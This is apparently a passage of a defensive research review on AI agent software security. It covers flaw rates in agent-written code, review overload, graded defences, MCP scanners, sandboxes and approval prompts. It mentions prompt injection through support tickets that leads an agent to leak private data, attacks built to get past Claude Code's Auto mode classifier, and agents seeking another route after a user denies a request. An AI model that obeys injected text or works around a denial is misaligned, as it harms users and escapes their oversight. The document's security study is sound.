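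| Wait for other releases | Every release waits | All fixes skip the wait | Half the fixes skip the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| One day | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 |
| Seven days | 0.0142 | 0.0012 | 0.0077 |

If every fix is exempt from the waiting period, waiting a week is the best of the three choices and does less than a tenth as much harm as it would without the exemption. Even waiting a month would do little damage, because the releases still delayed contain no urgent fixes.

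The last column is more realistic for agents, whose release notes often mention a security fix only in passing. If the organisation recognises half of the fixes, the other five are delayed along with ordinary updates, and a one-day waiting period is again the best choice. Clear labels on security fixes would therefore make long waiting periods much safer.

An attacker with a stolen publishing token could also abuse labels by calling a malicious release an urgent security fix. If users trusted the publisher's label, every malicious release could skip the wait, and the harm would go back up to 0.010. A notice from someone who doesn't control the release, such as CISA, is safer to rely on. A blanket seven-day wait would prevent users from following a US directive, cited by Garrity, that recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is under attack or carries other serious risks.

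CISA's catalogue is too incomplete to be the only trigger for installing an update, though. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

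## Studies of code and fixes written by AI agents

AI agents now write many of the code changes that introduce or fix flaws, and they have clearly increased the amount of code that people have to check. Studies disagree about whether code written by agents has more flaws than code written by people, and there is little evidence so far that agents have made security fixes arrive sooner.

Most of these studies count pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can examine before somebody merges them. According to Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's*, the share of pull requests that detectably came from agents rose from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. Greptile sells AI code review, so its customers may use agents more than most developers do.

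### Five agents and human contributors

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. In 8,933 of them, Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that suggest one of eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

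No type of weakness was significantly more common in the agents' code as a whole. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. But the agents differed a lot from one another:

| Author | Pull requests searched | With a suspicious pattern | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 4.6% | 52 |
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | 96 |
| Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | 63 |
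| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 495 |

Claude Code's 9.5% represents only about 23 pull requests. Its pull requests were also much longer than the others, so each had more chances to match a pattern. Per line, Claude Code's rate was only slightly above the human rate. The figure for all agents mostly reflects Codex, which supplied 59% of the agent pull requests in the search.

The human pull requests that Kraishan describes as a matched baseline are loosely matched to the agent ones. Only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human sample. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the risky ones for themselves. Some of the "human" code was probably written with AI help, since the label depends on which account opened the pull request.

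Pattern searches also can't find most of the flaws in agent software described earlier. For example, code that identifies a sender by display name looks normal. Searches can also report flaws that aren't there. One of Kraishan's patterns for path traversal matched ordinary lines that import other files, which inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

### A scan of real coding sessions

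*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. The researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publicly log their work with agents. The logs show which lines the agent wrote. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the security warnings that the commit added. The paper first came out in April 2026, and the figures here are from the September update.

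| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and an agent together | 0.15 |
| An agent, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

Code written almost entirely by an agent, a practice often called vibe coding, had 3.8 times as many warnings per line as human code. Code that people and agents wrote together had a rate close to that of human code. If agents simply wrote worse code, the jointly written code would probably have had more warnings too. The difference may come from how closely people supervised the work, or from the kinds of projects people leave to an agent.

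The warning rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all the lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, even allowing for rounding, although vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. The human-only commits would then have to contain a very large number of lines. Some of those lines could come from generated or copied files, which would lower the warning rate without making the code safer.

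One Semgrep rule produced 33% of all the new warnings. It flags automated GitHub workflows that refer to outside code by a name that can later point to different code, instead of by an exact commit. This is a real weakness, similar to an unpinned plugin, but we can infer little from it about how well an agent writes programs. Baumann and colleagues call all the new warnings vulnerabilities, though nobody checked how many were real.

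The two studies also cover different mixes of products. About 69% of the *SWE-chat* sessions used Claude Code, while Kraishan's agent sample was mostly Codex. Claude Code had the highest rate in Kraishan's data, so the difference in products could explain part of the disagreement.

### Existing flaws as templates for new ones

In real projects, it's hard to separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the task. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents the same task twice and changing only the surrounding code.

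The researchers found 20 places in five real C and C++ projects that once had a known memory error. They removed the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere. In one copy of the project, that code included the necessary safety check, such as checking that data fits into the memory reserved for it, but in the other copy it did not. The researchers then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original error.

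When the similar code was unsafe, the share of secure results fell for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

The effect was much smaller in a test with 96 web applications, where the agent had to write a new application in a folder that already held unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications in the folder, flawed ones lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was probably smaller because the agents didn't need to read the existing code for this task. Existing applications had little effect when their flaws couldn't occur in the new one.

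Instructions to the agent changed the size of the effect in the C and C++ projects:

| Added instruction | Gap between safe and unsafe surroundings |
|---|---|
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Don't copy bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The top row matters because instruction files often ask agents to follow a project's conventions. If the project has old flaws, that instruction may lead agents to add more of them.

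The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. When the researchers asked three of them to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and three of the five models never did.

Sun and colleagues deliberately chose places where a serious mistake was possible and similar code existed nearby, so the 35-point gap isn't an estimate for everyday programming. Blocking one attack input also doesn't prove that code is secure. The study didn't test people, who copy old code too. The same mistake about display names appeared 13 times in OpenClaw's messaging adapters, and either human or AI copying could have produced that pattern. Either way, a maintainer who fixes a flaw should also look for copies of it, because an agent may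 use a remaining copy as a model for the next feature.

### Why tests and field studies disagree

Published flaw rates for AI-written code range from a few percent to 100%. Much of this variation comes from the choice of tasks. Kraishan cites an early study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable, but the researchers had picked situations where security mattered. If one code change in twenty touched such a situation and an agent got 40% of those wrong, only 2% of all its changes would have a flaw of this kind. A high flaw rate in tests is therefore compatible with a low rate in projects.

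*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) repeats another well-known figure: 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests. Those samples were also written for a test, not accepted into a project. The same paper cites a scan of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness. That figure can't be compared with Kraishan's 2.9% either, because the scan counts whole files and Kraishan counts the added lines in a pull request.

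How researchers look for flaws can almost determine what they find. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, report that every AI-generated script they examined had exploitable vulnerabilities. They had three chatbots write nine short scripts and asked Claude Code to list up to five problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum. This shows that Claude Code will find five things to criticise in a short script, and it would probably do the same with one written by a person. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 17 types of problem, including unused code and a missing time limit on web requests.

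Field studies usually cover code that people have already filtered. In *SWE-chat*, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. Reviewers can also ask for corrections before merging a pull request. A low rate of flaws in a project could therefore mean that the agent writes good code or that people filtered out the flaws, which is more work for them.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that studies of real projects generally don't compare AI-written code with human-written code that does the same job. These studies can describe the code that enters a project, but without that comparison they can't show whether an AI or a person would have written the safer version.

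### Security fixes with signs of AI authorship

Agents also write security fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by September 23, 2026. Many advisories link to the commit that fixed the flaw, and some coding agents name themselves as co-authors in the commit message. The researchers searched for these credits, for accounts that belong to agents, and for commits that added an agent's instruction or settings files.

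The study found 469 advisories with at least one sign of AI use. In 448 of them, a commit credited an AI tool. In the other 21, the only sign was a commit that added files for an agent, which doesn't show who wrote the fix.

| Period | Share of all reviewed advisories with a sign of AI |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 1.0% |
| January to September 2026 | 4.1% |
| July to September 2026, by month | 6.4% to 9.9% |

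These signs don't prove that an AI wrote the fix. Anyone can type a co-author line, and the line doesn't show whether the agent wrote the whole fix or only a comment. The linked commit may also be a test or a release instead of the fix. The search first produced 498 advisories, but in 29 of them "Devin" was a human contributor with that first name, not the AI agent.

The true share could just as easily be higher. Developers can leave out the credit, and some ways of merging a pull request delete it. The total also includes advisories that link to no commit, so the researchers could not check those for signs of an AI tool. Claude appears in 306 of the 448 direct credits, but this may only mean that it adds a credit more consistently than other tools do.

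Segal and colleagues also measured how long GitHub took to review an advisory after its publication. On the most common route, advisories with signs of AI waited a median of 7.4 days, compared with 5.3 days for others published in the same weeks. The study didn't measure how long developers took to write a fix, which normally happens before publication, so whether agents shorten that work is still unknown.

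Agents can also introduce new flaws while working on security. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 from agents. Recurring weaknesses in these 675 included injection flaws and path traversal, which are also among the most common types in the MCP records. Security fixes from agents therefore need review as much as any other change.

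### Whether reviewers can keep up

The clearest sign of overload is the backlog in GitHub's own review of advisories. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports that the company published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly output, and still fell behind. Segal and colleagues found that advisories that projects published themselves on GitHub in January took a median of 0.4 days to appear in GitHub's reviewed database, while those published in September took 41.4 days.

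Reviewed advisories trigger Dependabot, a GitHub service that warns projects about vulnerable libraries, so a team that relies on those warnings could learn about a fix six weeks late, compared with the one-week waiting period in the previous section's example. But the delay is caused by a large number of vulnerability reports, and nobody has shown how many of the flaws were in AI-written code.

The evidence on reviewing code changes is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more and more agent-written changes get a human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks smaller samples from public projects, shows that many are still merged without one.

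| Source | Period | Merged agent pull requests with no human review |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Early 2026 | Close to 14%, the human rate |
| Amplifying | May 7 to June 5, 2026 | 44.3% of 230 |
| Amplifying | July 16 to August 14, 2026 | 54.5% of 268 |

Amplifying's newer figures look worse, but the samples are small and the mix of agents may have changed. Human review rates differed greatly by agent. In the May and June sample, 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 33.3% of Claude Code's.

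The comparison with human code also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if these developers count as independent, and less if they don't. The study can't settle whether they should count. They didn't write the code, but they may be too invested in the task to question it.

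AI reviewers make the records even harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests in the same projects. Among those with a recorded review, a person took part in reviewing 42% of the agent pull requests and 47% of the human ones. Only AI agents reviewed the rest. About a quarter of the human comments on agent code were commands to an agent, not remarks on the code.

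An approval from a person's account doesn't show that a person read the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where the lead's account approved 88 of the engineers' pull requests, all through AI agent sessions. In two other cases, an engineer approved a change on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals and both changes were merged without the fix.

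Reviews also seem to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. Kraishan found that Claude Code's long pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, found a much larger increase. According to Osmani's summary in *Agentic Code Review*, median review time rose by 441.5% as teams moved from low to high use of AI, while the average only roughly doubled. Hyrax (2026) adds that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells software for measuring development teams, and teams that adopted AI may have changed in other ways at the same time. Still, if reviewers had too much to read, one would expect longer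 waits and more skipped reviews.

### More changes or more flaws in each

The number of new flaws equals the number of changes times the average number of flaws per change, so doubling either doubles the total. But the two increases affect a team differently if it is already reviewing as much as it can.

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month, containing four flaws in total. It can review 100 changes a month, and reviewers catch half of the flaws in the changes they review, so two flaws a month reach users. These values are invented, but the last two rows use the ratios between agent and human code from Kraishan (0.63) and *SWE-chat* (3.8).

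| Case | Changes | Flaws per 100 changes | Flaws introduced | Flaws caught | Flaws that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the flaws per change | 100 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Twice as many changes | 200 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Three times as many changes, Kraishan's ratio | 300 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Same number of changes, *SWE-chat*'s ratio | 100 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

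Doubling the number of changes triples the number of flaws that reach users, because nobody reviews the extra 100, while doubling the flaws per change only doubles it. Once reviewers are fully occupied, an increase in the number of changes therefore matters more than the same percentage increase in flaws per change. In the fourth row, three times as many flaws get through even though the code is cleaner than before. The last row shows that a large enough drop in quality would still outweigh the effect of more changes.

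In fast-growing agent projects, the number of changes is probably the bigger problem. OpenClaw's monthly code changes rose almost eightfold between December 2025 and May 2026, which is more than the difference in flaw rates that either study found. Epoch AI counted 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository from April 2025 to June 2026, or about 500 a month. An outside company would have to read about 16 a day to review every change to this one agent.

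The example assumes that reviewers pick changes at random. A team that always reads changes to permission checks, credentials and the release process would catch more of the serious flaws in the same time. AI reviewers could also raise the limit, since their capacity can grow with the number of changes. The agents in Sun and colleagues' study found most of their own flaws when asked, but the researchers analysed only reviews of code known to be flawed. It is still unknown how many false alarms the same agents would raise on sound code, and how much human time those would take.

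## Tests of defences: what has a measured effect and what rests on advice

Reviewers can't read every change, so a company has to decide which other defences to spend time on. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and found strong evidence for one, moderate for six and weak for eight. The one with strong evidence does little for AI tools. Nobody has measured the effect of least privilege, the defence practitioners recommend most often.

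### How the grades work

Lbath and colleagues took the best evidence for each defence and asked:

- whether it shows a security outcome (such as fewer vulnerabilities), a process outcome (such as more merged patches) or no outcome
- whether it comes from use at scale, a limited study of real software or a benchmark
- whether independent researchers, the organisation using the defence or a vendor measured it
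- whether a second organisation or several years of data confirm it

Evidence is strong if it shows a confirmed security outcome in use at scale, and moderate if it shows any other measured outcome on real software. All other evidence is weak, including any that comes only from a vendor. A defence with weak evidence may still work. None of the studies tested a defence against attackers who use AI.

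| Defence | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface | Moderate | Leaving out unneeded parts removed 50% to 85% of an operating-system kernel's attack surface |
| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half the vulnerable machines had the patch after 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates |
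| Automated library updates | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of the proposed security updates, and 3% broke the build |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged 69% of one programme's patches |
| Compartmentalisation | Moderate | After Chrome separated websites from one another, reports of one type of bypass fell from nine to two in six months |
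| AI systems that detect intrusions | Weak | One vendor reported that 80% of alerts were correct over 120 days |
| Least privilege | Weak | No measured outcome |

Memory-safe languages stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript are already memory-safe. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 47,647 MCP repositories in *VIPER-MCP*, and 83.7% were servers written in one of these languages. OpenClaw uses JavaScript and TypeScript, and it still had hundreds of advisories. No language has a built-in check for whether the user meant to allow a particular file path or sender.

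Any user can reduce their attack surface by uninstalling plugins and disconnecting MCP servers they don't use, because an attacker can't misuse a tool that has been removed. The kernel figure measures how much the researchers removed, not how many attacks this prevented.

The evidence for automatic updates comes from studies published in 2009 and 2015, one of which covered 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Lbath and colleagues group automatic updates with frequent releases, and they say the effect of frequent releases has not been measured. The Firefox comparison described earlier comes closest to measuring that effect, but it counted known flaws, not attacks.

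Automated library updates help SDK fixes reach the products built with those SDKs. The updates broke the build in 3% of cases, which is a small drawback. However, another study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that most projects kept outdated libraries.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. Fixed rules for tool calls did well in the small Progent test described earlier, but a benchmark result like that counts as weak evidence. Weak evidence isn't a good reason to skip least privilege, because part of its effect follows from how it works. For example, an attacker can't delete anything with a stolen token that lacks delete permission.

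### Code-scanning rules written for agents

Ordinary code scanners miss most flaws in agent software, partly because their rules target mistakes typical of websites. To test whether better rules would help, Zhang and colleagues studied 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 1, 2026, and turned the recurring mistakes into 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. After writing the rules, they collected 217 later advisories and tested the rules on them once.

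| Scanner | Caught with existing rules | Caught after adding the agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The rules did about as well on the earlier advisories (65.5% and 79.0%), so the researchers hadn't just fitted them to old cases. The gains were largest for mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern. In 15 of the advisories, the program followed a symbolic link to a place it shouldn't have reached. Semgrep caught none of these with its existing rules, and 13 with the new rules added. Incomplete blocklists were much harder to detect, because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one.

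These percentages come from a lenient measure, though. A flaw counted as caught if the scanner gave any warning in any file that the fix later changed, even if the warning was about something else. A scanner can therefore score well by giving many warnings, and most of Semgrep's warnings about OpenClaw's current code were false alarms, as described earlier. CodeQL did no better, with three real problems in a sample of 25 warnings.

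Two of the narrow rules that found real problems check for error responses that reveal internal details and for sandboxes that are off by default. The new CodeQL rules finished in seconds to minutes, so a team could run a small selection of them on every release.

### Confirming flaws in MCP servers automatically

A scanner can avoid most false alarms by testing each suspected flaw, as VIPER-MCP does for MCP servers. VIPER-MCP first traces whether a tool's argument can reach a shell command, a file path or a web request without a proper check. It then runs the server with a test agent, rewording the request until the argument gets through or the attempts run out. It counts a flaw only if the test produces a visible effect.

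Sun and colleagues used VIPER-MCP to scan 39,884 server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one per 376 repositories. So far, 67 of these flaws have CVE numbers. In the much smaller scan described earlier, code checkers matched a weakness in 86% of repositories. The true share of vulnerable servers probably lies between these figures, since VIPER-MCP looks for only three types of flaw and counts only those it can trigger.

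The researchers also compared it with two other scanners:

| Scanner | False alarms on 130 servers judged sound | Missed among 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 (7.7%) |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |

This comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were its own discoveries. Even if all ten misses were among the other 63, it would have caught 84% of those. Its lack of false alarms is also less surprising because it reports a vulnerability only after it detects an effect. Cisco's scanner mostly analyses tool descriptions, which don't show what the code does with an argument.

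A full test took 15 minutes per server on average, so a marketplace could feasibly run one on every new version. But the results depend heavily on the model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was used to write and score the test requests, the tool triggered almost nothing because the model refused to help.

### Sandboxes and their own flaws

Scanners will miss some flaws, so it helps to limit the damage a compromised plugin can do. A sandbox does this, but it is also software and can have flaws of its own. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (*AI Code Sandboxes*, 2026) compared five products that run AI-written code. They installed each one with default settings on a Linux machine and checked whether code inside could reach 14 system features linked to past escapes. They also counted the published flaws in each product's isolation engine.

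| Product | Type of isolation | Risky features reachable | Flaws that could allow escape, May 2024 to May 2026 | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 of 14 | 0 | Current |
| e2b (self-hosted) | Small virtual machine | 7 of 14 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 11 of 14 | 0 | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
| Daytona | Container | 11 of 14 | 4 | Current |
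| arrakis | Small virtual machine | 12 of 14 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

Nobody tried to break out of these sandboxes, so the table can't show which is hardest to escape. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. The zero for microsandbox may only mean that few people have looked for flaws in its engine, which has no published flaws of any kind and no public programme of automated testing.

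The engines' developers did not cause the long delays. For the engines behind e2b, Daytona and arrakis, developers released a fix for each published flaw on the same day as its advisory. Those dates don't show how long the repairs took, because the developers had agreed in advance when to publish. gVisor's developers released fixes for recent flaws five to 15 months before the CVE records appeared.

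The delays came from the products built on these engines. Arrakis stayed on one engine version while 12 newer ones came out, and missed fixes for two serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b was at least 44 days behind on a fix for another. Daytona gets its engine fixes promptly, but users must change its source code to add five of the seven extra Linux protections the researchers tried. A buyer should therefore ask how a sandbox gets its updates as well as how it isolates code.

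Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who tire of this may give the agent more access than it needs or turn the sandbox off.

### Pins, signatures and private marketplaces

Version control can ensure that users run the version somebody reviewed. Studies of signed releases and private marketplaces are hard to find, and neither is among the 15 graded defences, so the case for them is based mostly on how they work.

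A pin is reliable only if the installer compares the files it received with the fingerprint the reviewer recorded, a check that was missing in Plugin4Shell. The pin also has to cover the plugin's libraries, or an attacker could change one of those instead.

A signature, by contrast, shows who approved the files. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and the installer checks the signature with a matching public key. If Cursor's editor had required Anthropic's signature on the Claude Code extension, an attacker who controlled only the marketplace cache couldn't have supplied an altered copy. But a signature doesn't show that the code is safe, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign malware. Publishers should therefore store the key separately from the token that uploads releases.

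With a private marketplace, a company keeps its own copies of reviewed versions and lets agents install only those. A malicious update from the publisher then can't reach users until someone approves it. But the company has to protect the marketplace, since an attacker who gets in could reach every user at once. Fixes also wait until someone copies them over, and when nobody has that job the wait can be long, as with the 399 and 471 days in the sandbox comparison.

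None of these defences works fully for a remote MCP server, which may have no release to pin. A client can save a fingerprint of each tool's description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the description changes. This check can't detect a server that keeps the same description but starts returning different results.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Many agents rely on users to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users approve without reading.

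Anthropic also tested people with commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier in Claude Code's Auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Even fresh testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue is only part of the problem. The prompts may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent was approved to act without asking each time, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see what the script will do.

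Anthropic used these results to justify making Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 89% comes from a fixed set of commands, so it doesn't cover attacks designed to get past Auto mode, like the one described earlier. How often the classifier blocks harmless commands also matters, because frequent interruptions would push users towards turning it off.

Asking people to check everything the classifier allows wouldn't help much. If people and the classifier missed dangerous commands independently, 9.5% would get past both, compared with 11% for the classifier alone.

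People may do better with larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, although many of those rejections probably weren't about security. Frequent approval isn't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

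*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that when a user denies a request, the agent typically looks for another way to finish the task. A user who objects to the task itself has to say so, or set a rule that also covers other ways of doing it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. Permanent approval saves effort but gradually widens what the agent may do, while a sandbox can safely replace many prompts if someone configures it correctly. A third option is to ask only about risky actions. The paper described this in May as still academic, but Claude Code's Auto mode now comes close to it.

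### What practitioners and the NSA recommend

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied what OpenClaw users say about security. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, found 162 that described concrete security concerns, and extracted 543 suggestions from the comments. The table sets these suggestions beside the closest defence that Lbath and colleagues graded.

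| Advice | Share of suggestions | Closest graded defence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access | 27% | Least privilege (weak) |
| Isolate the agent | 17% | Compartmentalisation (moderate) |
| Monitor and log its actions | 14% | AI intrusion detection (weak) |
| Check skills and plugins | 12% | None |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | None |
| Require human approval | 10% | None |
| Reduce network exposure | 10% | Smaller attack surface (moderate) |

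The most common advice addresses the most common problem, access failures, which made up 35.3% of the weaknesses that Akhond and colleagues identified in the Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Some of the advice is easy to follow, such as giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests. But the shares measure how often people repeat a suggestion, not how well it works. None of the seven headings covers installing updates quickly, which was essential for anyone running Langflow on the internet.

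OpenClaw's maintainers made similar changes in response to two of the issues. They added a screen for approving pending actions and improved the logging, which had made prompt injections hard to investigate.

The NSA, the US intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, released guidance on MCP on May 20. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026) says that login checks, access limits and input validation are still necessary but don't fully address the new risks. According to TechInformed, the agency also names other weaknesses, including poor approval processes, inconsistent implementations and limited logging.

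McClellan, in *The NSA's MCP security baseline*, picks out four requirements:

- Protect messages against tampering with cryptography.
- Apply least privilege to every tool call.
- Keep logs that reveal any later changes.
- Establish trust between clients, gateways and servers.

These measures would make attacks in transit harder and investigations easier. Protecting messages doesn't help against a malicious server, whose harmful tool description would arrive intact. The protocol also can't enforce all of this itself, and TechInformed notes that its specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to the developers of hosts, clients and servers.

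The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, catalogues risks but doesn't test defences. Akhond and colleagues cite it among the lists that cover agent risks such as tool misuse and poisoned memory.

### A review plan for one plugin

Suppose a company wants to use a Claude Code plugin that lets the agent search support tickets, save attachments and post comments. The plugin is fictional. It contains a skill, a local MCP server and a hook that shows a greeting at the start of each session. The company first makes sure everyone has a version of Claude Code that checks pins, and then divides the work:

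| Subject | Check once | Recheck at every release | Enforce by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Create a token for one project with no right to delete | Look for new tools, permissions and web addresses | Run the server in a sandbox that can reach only the ticket system |
| Code | Read the server and ask the five boundary questions | Read the changes, including new libraries | Run narrow scanning rules and look up known flaws in libraries |
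| Skill | Read it as if it were a program | Read every changed sentence | Hold any release that changes it until someone approves |
| Hooks | Remove the greeting | Look for new hooks | Block any release that adds one |
| Version | Find out who can publish and how to report flaws | Check whether the publisher has changed | Compare fingerprints, and send an alert if a newer release has waited 30 days |

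The five questions from Zhang and colleagues lead to specific checks:

- **Text entering the prompt:** Customers write the tickets, so the company treats every ticket as untrusted.
- **Arguments:** The server should send search terms to the ticket system without passing them through a shell.
- **Files:** It should save attachments only in one folder, even if a file name or symbolic link points elsewhere.
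- **Data leaving:** The access token shouldn't appear in logs or error messages.
- **Callers:** The server should refuse requests from websites open in the developer's browser.

The company waits one day, as in the earlier calculation, before reviewing ordinary updates, but it reviews security fixes immediately. Release notes may not mention a security fix, so a scanning program also flags every change to path checks, permissions and login code for a quick look.

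Suppose a new version fixes the path check for attachments but also adds a hook that sends usage statistics to an outside address. The company automatically blocks the release because of the new hook. A reviewer sees that the path fix is urgent, because any customer can attach a file. The company copies the fix into its private marketplace without the hook and records a new fingerprint. If it couldn't separate the two changes, it could turn off the attachment tool until the publisher removed the hook.

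A ticket could still contain a prompt injection that gets the agent to post private information in a comment. The token allows comments, and the sandbox allows traffic to the ticket system, so neither would stop it. The company therefore requires a person to approve every comment that customers can see. The approval request shows the full text of the comment instead of a command, and the person sees few other requests, so they have a better chance of noticing a problem.
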